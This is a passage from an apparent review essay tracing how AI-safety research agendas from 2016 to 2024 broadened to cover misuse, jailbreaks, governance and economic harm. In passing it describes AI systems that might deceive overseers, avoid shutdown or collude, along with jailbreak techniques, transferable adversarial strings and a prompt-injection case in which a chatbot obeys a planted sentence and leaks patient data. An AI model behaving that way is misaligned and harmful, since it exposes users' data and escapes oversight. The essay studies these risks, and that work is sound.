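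Six months later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also included malicious use in machine-learning safety. It defined the field as research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. Hendrycks and colleagues said that recent large models had brought new safety challenges and that researchers often didn't know which problems to prioritise, and they proposed four.

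Robustness means withstanding unusual events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring covers watching for malicious use, checking a system's predictions and finding its hidden functions. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even where those values are hard to specify. Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce broader risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

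Hendrycks and colleagues discussed misuse mainly in relation to monitoring. They expected malicious users to try new methods, because companies can recognise and block the familiar ones. They proposed anomaly detectors, programs that flag activity unlike anything seen before. A detector could switch the system to a safe mode and alert a person. It would need to catch most real cases without raising so many false alarms that people ignored it, and attackers might use machine learning to evade it. Existing detectors were not very good. Those for large images could not reliably flag even random noise as abnormal.

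Gabriel and colleagues define systemic safety as the safety of the larger context in which people deploy a system. Even a robust, well-aligned model is dangerous if an intruder can take over the computer it runs on. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reuses the four headings and includes under systemic safety the use of established software-security methods to run AI systems in secure environments. Despite the similar names, systemic safety differs from structural risk in covering cyberattacks, which have a culprit whom someone could stop.

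The agenda's introduction cites structural pressures as a reason for doing the research. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to take shortcuts, as when Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to keep up with its rivals and two crashes killed 346 people. They add that regulators usually act only after a catastrophe, and that lobbying can obstruct them. They conclude that a strong community of technical researchers could make safety cheaper for companies and give regulators ready-made solutions to require, not that safety researchers should study competition and regulation. Their definition of the field likewise includes only machine-learning research.

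Because it takes a technical frame, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treats the flash crash as an example of the rare shocks that a robust system should survive. Critch and Krueger had used the crash to illustrate what happens when many owners' systems interact. Both descriptions are fair, but the first leads to better testing of each system, while the second leads to asking who should oversee all of them.

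### The same people at different widths

Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 agenda and the 2021 agenda on machine-learning safety. David Krueger, whom Amodei and colleagues thanked in 2016, co-wrote the 2020 agenda and is the last author of the one that Anwar and colleagues published in 2024. Outsiders with wider interests therefore did not simply displace the people who had worked on accidents.

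The overlap is weaker evidence that anyone had changed their mind. The 2016 authors already supported work on the themes they left out, as Amodei and Steinhardt showed by joining the malicious-use report by Brundage and colleagues. It is also unclear from the names who decided what each document would cover. The malicious-use report lists its 26 authors in order of contribution, with Steinhardt fourteenth and Amodei last. Krueger's role in 2024 was advisory. The other three 2016 authors, Olah, Christiano and Mané, signed none of the five documents from 2018 to 2021.

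Some researchers worked on both broad and narrow documents. Tom Everitt was first author of the 2018 survey with the policy section and second author of the 2021 DeepMind agenda that left policy out. Gabriel also worked on that agenda and later led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which is far broader. These researchers seem to have chosen the scope to suit each document, so any one paper's scope is a poor guide to what its authors cared about.

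## What the surveys of 2023 and 2024 added

Two alignment surveys led from Chinese universities came out about a month apart in the autumn of 2023, and they differed sharply in scope. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) mostly covered training methods, interpretability, attacks and evaluation. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) divided the field into four parts, one of which was governance. Both groups had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a survey's date doesn't determine its scope.

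Two longer documents followed in 2024. Anwar and colleagues published the first in April and revised it in September. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) appeared in December and covered technical risks, misuse and governance together. Seven of the nine people who wrote the narrow survey of 2023 also worked on it.

The contents lists give a rough idea of how much room each group found for three subjects that the 2016 agenda had left to others:

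| Survey | Main text | Misuse | Economic effects | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 46 pages | One paragraph | Part of a paragraph | None |
| Ji and colleagues | 57 pages | About half a page | A few sentences | 5 pages |
| Anwar and colleagues | 105 pages | 6 pages | 5 pages | 13 pages |
| Shi and colleagues | 88 pages | 9 pages | No section | 13 pages |

The surveys expanded mainly to cover rules and malicious users, and much less to cover the harm that comes from ordinary commercial use. Governance takes up about 9% of the text in Ji and colleagues' survey, 12% in Anwar and colleagues' and 15% in Shi and colleagues'. Economic effects received much less attention, with a section of their own in only one of the four documents. All figures are approximate, and those for Ji and colleagues come from their February 2024 revision and those for Anwar and colleagues from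 the September version.

Anwar and colleagues discuss values and trustworthiness alongside these subjects, in a chapter that fills about a third of their main text. At least a third of their more than 200 research questions also fall outside the technical chapters, which contain the first 131.

### Harms that appear mainly as motivation

Shen and colleagues discuss misuse and social harm in a chapter on why language models need alignment. They follow DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of harms in separating observed risks from anticipated ones. The observed risks they list are prejudiced or invented answers, cheaply produced disinformation, code for cyberattacks, help with lethal weapons, carbon emissions and disruption of the labour market. They cite an estimate that language models will affect around 80% of the American workforce. The anticipated risks are that more advanced systems could deceive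 their overseers, avoid shutdown or seek power.

The survey then presents alignment as a "technological solution" to these concerns. It later returns to stereotypes, toxicity and hate speech as things to measure, and to privacy in a section on attacks against aligned models. It doesn't return to disinformation campaigns, carbon emissions or lost jobs under any heading, and none of the seven future directions at the end concerns policy.

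Social harm is therefore a subject of research here only when a test can detect it in the model's output. Harm that depends on what people do with a good answer, or what employers do with a good product, is used to justify research that does not address it. Hendrycks and colleagues argued similarly in 2021, when they cited competition between companies as a reason for more technical work.

Shen and colleagues regarded their scope as broad. They complained that earlier reviews of language-model alignment dealt almost entirely with outer alignment, which means giving a system a training objective that matches what its designers want. They added inner alignment, which means that the trained system really pursues that objective, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network performs. By a "holistic understanding" they meant one that covered more of the technical field.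 They also wanted to bring alignment researchers together with the people who make language models more capable.

### Governance inside the alignment cycle

Ji and colleagues take alignment to mean making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and they split that aim into four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). A robust system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. An interpretable system has reasoning that people can follow, and doesn't hide it. A controllable system accepts human direction and correction, and doesn't resist shutdown. An ethical system respects society's norms, for instance by not discriminating against particular groups. They regard all four objectives as steps towards alignment, not as ends in themselves.

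Three of the themes that the 2016 agenda left out fit under these objectives. Attacks on a system are a matter of robustness, transparency is close to interpretability, and fairness is part of ethicality. Governance is introduced separately.

Ji and colleagues describe alignment as a cycle of forward and backward alignment. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. They give it feedback on its behaviour and try to make sure it still behaves well when conditions differ from those in training, which is the 2016 problem of distributional shift. In backward alignment, people check whether the trained system is aligned ("assurance"), make rules for it ("governance"), and correct the requirements based on what they learn. The corrected requirements then guide the next round of training. Ji and colleagues want assurance and governance to happen throughout a system's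 life, including before training starts.

The company with the medical chatbot, for example, might train it to name a dose only when it has a source. Testers might then find that it still guesses when parents write in Spanish, and the company would add Spanish to the requirements. If a health regulator then required a pharmacist to review every dose, that would be backward alignment too.

Ji and colleagues argue that tests can't give full confidence in how a system will behave in practice, because they don't account for the complexity of the real world. They also think a shared goal unites the alignment field, since its methods have little in common. On that view, a law that requires developers to test their systems belongs to alignment as much as a training technique does.

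Ji and colleagues include a table that matches each line of research to the objectives it serves. They mark no technical method as primarily serving more than two of the four objectives, but they mark all five governance entries, from government regulation to rules on open-source models, as primarily serving all four. It is hard to see how international coordination would make a model's reasoning easier to follow, except by getting developers to do the interpretability research. The table shows that governance might help with anything, which is a rather weak reason for counting it as part of alignment in particular.

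In their five pages on governance, Ji and colleagues mostly report other people's proposals, sorted by who would act. Governments need a process for setting standards, a register that lets them see what developers are building, and a way to enforce the rules. Companies should assess risks before developing a system, before training it and before releasing it, and then keep monitoring it. Third parties can audit the company, the model or a product built on the model. Ji and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that laboratories working towards AGI should take precautions such as risk assessments before release and outside audits.

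Ji and colleagues go into more detail on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters say that outside testers will find flaws faster and that a few large laboratories will have less power. Critics worry that users will retrain the models for harmful purposes. An open model can also help people attack closed ones. Zou and colleagues used versions of the open model Vicuna to develop strings of text that bypass a model's safeguards, and the same strings worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Ji and colleagues do not settle whether models should be open-source, but they report a prevailing view that releasing the models available at the time did not pose significant risks.

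In 2018, Everitt and colleagues found hardly any public policy on AGI to describe. Five years later, Ji and colleagues could report draft laws, company commitments and outside tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Governance chapters must have grown partly because there was more governance to describe.

A year later, Shi and colleagues had even more to report on governance. They used "AI Governance" as a search term and collected policy papers from governments and international organisations as well as research from the usual computing conferences. They sorted the field into four "basic" areas (value misalignment, robustness to attack, misuse and the risks of autonomous AI) and several "related" ones, including governance, interpretability and the safety of AI agents. Governance received more pages than misuse, although it was only a related area. Ji and colleagues had ranked governance higher but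 given it less than half as much space.

### What makes a challenge sociotechnical

Anwar and colleagues think nearly every difficulty with language models is sociotechnical in a broad sense, because people write the training text and train the models, and other people live with the results. They use the term more narrowly to sort their 18 challenges. Seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern development and deployment methods, and they call the remaining five sociotechnical: which values a model should have, misuse, untrustworthy systems, economic disruption and governance.

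These five challenges meet two criteria. They mainly require expertise from outside AI, so researchers have to collaborate closely with other disciplines. They also require researchers to study a model as part of a larger system that includes groups, companies, the economy and politics. Anwar and colleagues list disciplines that could help with each challenge, including networking for misuse, social work for untrustworthy systems and journalism for governance.

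The criterion about expertise is a matter of degree. Anwar and colleagues tell their machine-learning readers that a large proportion of the sociotechnical challenges are also technical, and that a first-year graduate student could follow them. They see a clearer difference in method. Technical safety research relies heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests scored by computer. Sociotechnical research may also use benchmark scores, but alongside other sources such as interviews, law, history and the views of the people affected. A benchmark can measure how often the medical chatbot gives the right dose, but someone has to visit the clinics to learn whether nurses have stopped checking its answers.

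Anwar and colleagues defend this breadth by arguing that the sociotechnical challenges would persist even if researchers solved every technical problem in the earlier chapters. They also argue that an excessively narrow technical focus is itself a critical challenge, because it may produce technical fixes that ignore the social causes of a problem.

The argument is convincing for lost jobs, which better chatbots would not bring back, and for governance, since somebody would still have to decide what to permit. It is partly right for misuse, because full control of a model stops fraud only if the developer is honest. It is weakest for untrustworthy systems. Anwar and colleagues include harmful stereotypes and uneven performance across tasks under this heading, and better training and testing should remove much of both. They also include overreliance, which might get worse as systems improve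 and people stop checking them.

Governance also depends on technical research, because a regulator can't set a sensible limit on a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to measure. Anwar and colleagues count the lack of scientific understanding and technical tools among the obstacles to governing language models.

The challenge about values has no counterpart among the six themes of 2016. Here Anwar and colleagues ask whose values a model should follow, instead of continuing to take the developer's intent as the standard. Developers often aim for helpful, honest and harmless models, but people disagree about what those words require, and the aims can conflict when the most helpful action carries some risk. Without an open way of settling such conflicts, a small group of developers may impose its values on everyone else. The survey cites some evidence that models already reflect some societies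 more than others. Atari and colleagues found that language models' answers to psychological tasks most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Johnson and colleagues found that GPT-3's responses on issues such as gun control were closer to dominant American values than to those of other countries.

Anwar and colleagues also suggest that developers may adopt certain values largely because they are easy to work with. Honesty is harder to evaluate than helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers concentrate on the other two. A method that brings in money sooner lets a company hire more people and buy more computing power, and the values that suit the method spread with it. They call these effects "lotteries", after Sara Hooker's argument that research ideas often win because they happen to suit the available hardware. Like Zwetsloot and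 Dafoe's account of the Uber crash, this is a structural explanation for what looks like an engineering decision.

The agenda ends the section by questioning whether "value alignment" is the right framework. The framework may encourage the belief that technology can solve a problem that partly needs other kinds of solution. It also tends to focus on a system in isolation, leaving out how people may use the system to exercise power over others.

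In 2024, Anwar and colleagues gave priority to challenges that are not speculative, that researchers can start on now and that matter for current or forthcoming models. Misuse, lost jobs and governance all met this standard. Amodei and colleagues had set themselves much the same standard in 2016 but ended up with five kinds of accident. Anwar and colleagues name that narrower paper among their predecessors, and they criticise the DeepMind agenda of 2021 by Kenton and colleagues for lacking breadth because it considered only accidentally misspecified objectives.

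A broad concern of earlier agendas, argued by Critch and Krueger in 2020, was that many systems serving many owners could do harm together. Anwar and colleagues take up a version of this problem in their technical chapter on scientific understanding. Agents built on the same model may all fail at once, or they may collude, and the research questions include whether developers could build "watchdog" agents to detect collusion. A different chapter covers who should oversee these agents, which by the criterion about expertise is largely a question for different people.

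### Where the six themes of 2016 went

Each of the six themes that received one line in 2016 has a place in the agenda that Anwar and colleagues published eight years later:

| Theme in 2016 | Place in 2024 | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Untrustworthy systems: keeping information in its proper context | Sociotechnical |
| Fairness | Untrustworthy systems: harmful representation and other biases | Sociotechnical |
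| Security | Jailbreaks and prompt injections; poisoned training data and backdoors | Development and deployment |
| Abuse | Misuse of abilities that have both good and bad uses | Sociotechnical |
| Transparency | Tools for interpreting and explaining a model's behaviour | Development and deployment |
| Policy | Economic disruption; governance | Sociotechnical |

Security and transparency were the themes closest to ordinary machine-learning research, and each now has 17 research questions. One of the transparency questions is whether a model's written reasoning is the reasoning that produced its answer. Anwar and colleagues suspect that training on human approval may make the written reasoning less faithful, because people reward explanations they like.

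The 2016 distinction between attacking an AI system and attacking with one is harder to apply to language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the limits that the developer trained into the model. A fraudster who jailbreaks the medical chatbot to obtain a phishing message has attacked the system and then used it to attack a patient. Anwar and colleagues discuss jailbreaks in a technical chapter and phishing in a sociotechnical one, and they link the two. They add that a successful jailbreak is typically also a symptom of deeper faults in a model or its safety training, so researchers have reason to study jailbreaks even when nobody means harm.

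The surveys sort the jailbreaks in the literature into three groups. Some exploit gaps in safety training, such as by asking in a language the training barely covered. Others use tricks that also persuade people, such as telling the model to play a character. The rest are found by searching, manually or automatically, for text that happens to work. This text often looks like gibberish, which is easier to filter out because honest users seldom write anything like it.

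Another problem is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or a document. Current models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, since both reach them as text. A clinic's chatbot that summarises incoming letters might therefore obey a sentence in one of them and send out patients' details. The clinic and the user both want the right thing, so neither the training objective nor the user is at fault in the way envisaged in 2016. One proposed defence uses two models. The first takes the user's instructions and never sees the outside material, while the second reads that material and stores its findings where the first can pass them along without reading them. Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear how well this would work and how much it would reduce performance.

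The 2016 privacy question was about sensitive training data, while the 2024 heading is about context, since information may be proper in one setting and harmful in another. Anwar and colleagues worry particularly about settings with several agents. For example, a patient might tell a clinic's chatbot about a drinking problem, and the chatbot might mention it to an insurer's chatbot while arranging a payment.

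The themes grew at different rates. In the 2024 survey, abuse gets about six pages, the two successors to policy get about 18 between them, and fairness and privacy share roughly three with overreliance and uneven performance. This undercounts fairness a little, because Anwar and colleagues also discuss inequality in the section on economic disruption and the values of marginalised groups in the section on values. Even so, abuse overtook fairness, although the 2016 paper cited only one work on abuse and fairness already had a busy research community.

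Other surveys put the same themes elsewhere. Shen and colleagues treat privacy breaches as a kind of attack and bias as something to measure with benchmarks, which makes both technical problems. Shi and colleagues put privacy and social bias under value misalignment, alongside toxicity and ethics. Anwar and colleagues' choice follows from their view that the work mainly needs people from outside AI. None of these placements is plainly wrong, but a student who wants to work on bias could choose a very different department depending on which survey they followed.

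### Definitions that leave misuse out

Anwar and colleagues call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, and they note that this definition does not consider intentional harm. Their survey later covers misuse through misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and censorship, warfare, and biological and chemical weapons, though nearly all of these cases involve intentional harm.

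The definition might cover the phishing message if "unplanned" means unplanned by the developer, who never wanted the fraud. That reading would still exclude a censorship tool that a company builds for a government, because the company planned the result, and the chapter includes censorship too. Anwar and colleagues don't propose this reading.

Their rule for choosing challenges doesn't remove the difficulty either. They call a challenge foundational if safety and alignment would be very hard to assure without overcoming it. But if the definition of safety leaves out intentional harm, a developer could assure safety without doing anything about terrorists. The definition evidently had little effect on what the document included.

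Shi and colleagues avoid the problem with a small change of wording. They define the safety of language models as responsible development, deployment and use that avoids "unintended/intended harms", which covers misuse without further argument. But this makes the boundary between safety and security less clear. They describe security as protection from outside threats such as hacking and data breaches, and want to keep it separate from safety. Yet their definition of safety includes safeguards against adversarial attacks, and they make robustness to attack one of safety's four basic areas.

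Ji and colleagues have a related difficulty in deciding whether misuse belongs to alignment. They say in a footnote that misalignment does not account for every risk, since misuse and negligence also contribute. They place malicious use and races between developers on the edge of alignment, though well within AI safety. A system that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be doing exactly what the terrorist intends. Yet they count governance as one of the four parts of alignment, and they expect it to deal with such people.

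The arrangement makes some sense for races between developers, since common safety standards would reduce the pressure to release a system before it is properly aligned. Outside audits also serve alignment directly.

But the problems that Ji and colleagues list to explain the need for governance go well beyond this, and include displaced workers, monopolies and disinformation. Their survey also describes how Urbina and colleagues inverted their own drug-discovery model and produced 40,000 toxic molecules. All of these can happen with a system that does exactly what its user wants. The case against open-source models in the same chapter is almost entirely about misuse. Ji and colleagues thus include misuse in their account of what alignment work should do, although they exclude it from their account of alignment failures.

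Ji and colleagues could escape the contradiction by relying on human values, which their definition mentions alongside intentions. They move in this direction when they suggest that misuse is alignment with a badly motivated individual but not with "universally held human values". By that standard, a chatbot that writes phishing messages is misaligned however well it obeys. But a page or two earlier, they concede that universally consistent human values may not exist. This hardly matters for fraud or pathogens, which almost everyone condemns, but it matters a good deal for lost jobs, because people who share most of their values still disagree about how much disruption is acceptable and who should bear it. Gabriel and colleagues' four-party definition from 2024 at least includes society as one of the parties, although someone still has to judge how much harm to society is too much.

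Ji and colleagues admit that the boundaries of alignment are vague, and call their own broad version "an explicit choice". Their definition of alignment does not require that breadth. Shen and colleagues also define alignment by human values, but their survey has no chapter on governance.

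## Deployed language models as a cause

If their definitions didn't oblige alignment researchers to cover misuse and governance, an obvious explanation for why they did is that language models became products. On this explanation, misuse was largely hypothetical while the models stayed in laboratories. Once millions of people had access, some used the models for fraud and others trusted wrong answers. Developers had to deal with both problems, and surveys of the field covered them.

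If this is right, most of the new subjects in the surveys should be ones that people noticed when deployed language models were in use, and much of the evidence for them should also come from that use.

### Withholding GPT-2

The history starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had learned to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on the 2018 report about malicious use, co-wrote the announcement.

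The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers from GPT-2 without backing them up. OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months and looked for misuse along the way. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the search. The researchers monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and the researchers found no sign that they were writing code for it. The researchers thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. They couldn't rule out that governments or skilled criminals were working on misuse undetected.

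OpenAI's outside partners tested what GPT-2 could do. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make it write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next-largest version scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

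The episode gives limited support to the product explanation, because the fear of misuse came first and nine months of looking found hardly any misuse. But Solaiman and colleagues also predicted that someone would have a reason to build an easy public interface, because it was still hard to generate convincing messages in bulk without a person checking them. They thought unskilled people could then use such an interface to do harm. The following June, OpenAI opened its own interface, at first only to a small group of selected users.

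### Misuse on OpenAI's own service

The new interface, or API, let outside programmers send requests to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, while the model itself stayed on OpenAI's computers. This made misuse much easier for the company to detect. Anyone can run a downloaded copy of GPT-2 in private, so OpenAI could look for misuse of that model only by reading forums and consulting experts. With GPT-3, it could monitor how customers used the model and cut off those who broke its rules.

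OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the best early evidence for the product explanation. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared for the dangers that its staff and outside researchers predicted, such as misleading political content and malware written with Codex, its programming model. It also encountered misuse that it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

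As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of its model's output, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can make misleading content look popular. OpenAI also found that academic tests often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some measured only whether a model linked certain jobs with one gender, and some used multiple-choice questions although customers mostly wanted free text.

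OpenAI also noticed that its customers were producing advertising copy and summaries much faster, which sometimes displaced or created jobs. It said it didn't understand the net economic effect, and on the same day it published a research agenda on how Codex might affect the labour market. Amodei and colleagues had left such questions to others in 2016.

OpenAI's account of its own service doesn't break down the hundreds of cases or give a figure for total use, so a reader can't tell whether misuse was common. The claim that the misuse differed from the forecasts is easier to believe, since OpenAI was admitting that it had guessed wrong.

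### A model that does what users ask

Deployment also changed alignment research. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used requests from OpenAI's customers to train GPT-3 to do what people asked. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these rankings using the method that Christiano, Amodei and others had tried on computer games in 2017.

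The researchers called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to the full GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the source text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions in most cases. Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, but that its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when both were told to be toxic. They concluded that making models better at following intentions "also makes them easier to misuse". The same point applies to the fraudster's chatbot, but Ouyang and colleagues had measured a version of the problem. Two of them, Christiano and Schulman,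 had helped write the 2016 agenda, which included only one line on abuse.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked whose preferences the model now followed. Some of them were the preferences of the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers also influenced the model by writing the contractors' instructions. OpenAI's customers had an influence too, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. A customer might want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible, which those people may not want. The researchers thought it impossible to train one system to everyone's preferences.

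The discussion then turned to governance. Harmful uses are hard to limit without regulation if developers let anyone download language models, but most people have no access if a few organisations keep the models to themselves. An API allows monitoring, but the company decides what to permit.

The paper is good evidence for the explanation because technical researchers came to these wider questions through work on a product. But they gave the questions only a few pages near the end, and other authors later expanded them into chapters.

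### ChatGPT, jailbreaks and overreliance

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, with much the same training (OpenAI, 2022). The InstructGPT researchers had let their model answer harmful requests, but ChatGPT's developers tried to make it refuse inappropriate ones. It was free to use, and the company asked users to report harmful outputs, particularly those that could occur without deliberate provocation. Fortune (2023) reported that it reached a million users within about five days. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

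The product explanation fits jailbreaks better than any other subject. A user who wanted something harmful from InstructGPT could usually just ask for it. Jailbreaks are necessary only when a model refuses, and developers had much more reason to train models to refuse once the public was using them. Public use also meant that many more people were looking for ways around the refusals.

Overreliance also fits this explanation well. Anwar and colleagues mention an American lawyer who filed a brief citing a court case that ChatGPT had invented. They distinguish between users who fail to check an answer and users who act on one even though it contradicts what they already know. Developers often attach warnings to answers, but users can stop noticing them, so Anwar and colleagues suggest different colours for different grades of warning. They also propose studying programmers who use coding assistants,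 because coding tasks are usually well defined and vary in difficulty.

Researchers can't learn much about how trust in chatbots develops until people use them. But the general problem is older, and Anwar and colleagues cite psychological work from 1999 for the two kinds of error.

### Observed and anticipated misuse in the 2024 agenda

The misuse section of the agenda by Anwar and colleagues offers a more direct test. Six of its seven subsections describe kinds of misuse, and the last covers ways to recognise model-written text. The table sorts the evidence in the first six, based on the agenda's descriptions of the works it cites.

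| Kind of misuse | Evidence from actual use | Anticipated use and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Language models running malicious accounts on social media | Experiments with fake news; forecasts of cheap, personalised propaganda |
| Cyberattacks | None described | Possible phishing and malware; tests in which models jailbreak other models |
| Surveillance and censorship | Silencing of dissidents and of Palestinian accounts, in works from 2020 and 2021 | Forecasts of subtler censorship on a large scale |
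| Warfare | Drones in Ukraine; face recognition in Gaza; limited products for military planning | Forecasts of autonomous weapons that use language models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | None described | Small studies with conflicting results |
| Misuse in health and education | A mental-health non-profit that tried out AI therapy on users without their informed consent | Forecasts of cheating by students and poor marking by teachers |

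Only two of the six subsections, on misinformation and on health and education, describe an observed misuse of a language model, with one clear case each. Two more, on surveillance and warfare, describe real events that mainly involved other technology. The remaining two, on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, rely on tests and forecasts. If any AI in actual use counts, four of the six have some observed evidence. Classifying the subsections by the works they cite might add cyberattacks, since that subsection cites a security firm's reports.

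Anwar and colleagues say they are reviewing "plausible" misuses of present or future models, and they complain of a large gap between general statements of concern and rigorous research. On biological weapons, they cite two studies in which people with little background used language models to make progress towards dangerous pathogens, and two later ones in which the models helped no more than an internet search. They consider all of this work inconclusive.

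Anwar and colleagues also seem to have taken their list of misuses mainly from forecasts that predate the products. Misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and physical attacks were all in the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. Their survey has no subsection on medical spam or racist role-play, both of which OpenAI encountered on its service.

This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which researchers saw new harms and added them to the field. A weaker version, in which products made old worries urgent, is plausible. Anwar and colleagues gave priority to challenges that mattered for current or forthcoming models, and misuse more clearly meets that standard when anyone with an internet connection can use a model. But the weaker version is harder to test, since it would fit almost any list of worries.

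### Subjects further from the user

Economic disruption only partly fits the category of harms caused by deployed language models. Anwar and colleagues point out that it comes from changes in wages and in the demand for labour, rather than from models directly harming their users. These changes affect people who may never have used a chatbot. For example, OpenAI can see that a shopkeeper has asked its model for an advertisement, but it can't see that a copywriter has lost the commission as a result.

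Anwar and colleagues cite early evidence that language models have hurt certain kinds of work, but much of their section is about the longer term. They argue that if machines could do virtually every job, wages would fall to what it costs to use the machines. They also expect the high fixed cost of training to leave the market for the best models with one or a few sellers. Deployment made these questions more pressing, but economists would have asked many of them anyway.

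Their subsection on global economic development is even less related to what a developer could learn by monitoring requests. Deployed language models are also a poor explanation for the coverage of international governance, because researchers were discussing it well before ChatGPT. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues cited proposals for a global regulator. Critch and Krueger wanted outside oversight of AI in 2020, although they thought the systems of the time posed no risk of extinction.

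Products gave developers a reason to call for governance in general. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, acknowledges that the safeguards prevent certain kinds of misuse but have limits. It gives those limits as a reason for "anticipatory planning and governance" and more safety research. This does not amount to an argument for any particular treaty.

The narrow survey by Shen and colleagues is a further difficulty for this explanation, since they had seen the same products as those who wrote broader surveys. Widely used models evidently led them to cite disinformation and lost jobs as reasons for alignment research, but not to cover these problems as part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues had already put malicious use on a technical agenda in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

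### What companies with users published

If deployment draws research towards harms in use, the effect should be strongest at companies that have the users. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, invented facts and copyright. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

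Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' concerned any of these areas. Those are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not just those on safety. Some of the individual counts were tiny:

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
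| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |

None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.ai was already facing lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots. The companies' research covered invented facts and coding errors relatively well, and these are the faults paying customers are most likely to complain about. Deployment may therefore have directed research more towards what users disliked than towards what harmed them or other people.

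Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that publishes detailed evidence of harm may invite lawsuits and help its competitors. They also blame a concern with existential risk, which they think leads researchers to look for danger inside the model and neglect how people use it. They also say that companies' occasional public reports on harm deal almost only with malicious users and leave out profitable uses that may do as much damage. One such report, by Anthropic in 2025, described people using its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. By then, several of the old forecasts had come true. The surveys of 2023 and 2024 also gave more space to misuse than to the effects of ordinary commerce.

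The study has some serious limits. Its keyword search could easily miss a paper about diagnosis, because the medical terms that Strauss and colleagues list are hospitals, health insurance and clinicians. They left out system cards, where companies describe much of their testing for misuse, and the InstructGPT paper seems to be missing from their data. The counts for high-risk areas combine more than five years, so they can't show whether attention to these areas rose from an even lower level after ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues do find that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which they regard as mostly pre-release work, while attention to bias declined.

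Work on harms in use was probably a small part of what these companies published, even allowing for many missed papers. The companies may have done much more of this work without publishing it, as OpenAI's 2022 account of its monitoring suggests.

This may also help explain why the 2024 agenda contains so few observed cases. None of Anwar's co-authors on it lists a commercial AI developer as an affiliation. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers mostly learn about harms in use from press reports and from small or old collections of chats. The people who gave misuse a chapter worked mainly at universities and, without the companies' evidence of what users were doing, had to rely on experiments, news stories and earlier predictions.

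## The AI-ethics community as a cause

Some of the earlier work that Anwar and colleagues relied on came from the AI-ethics community, which was studying discrimination, surveillance and other present harms of AI years before ChatGPT. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), this community formed around principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and centred its work on the experiences of affected people, "with various levels of rigour and success".

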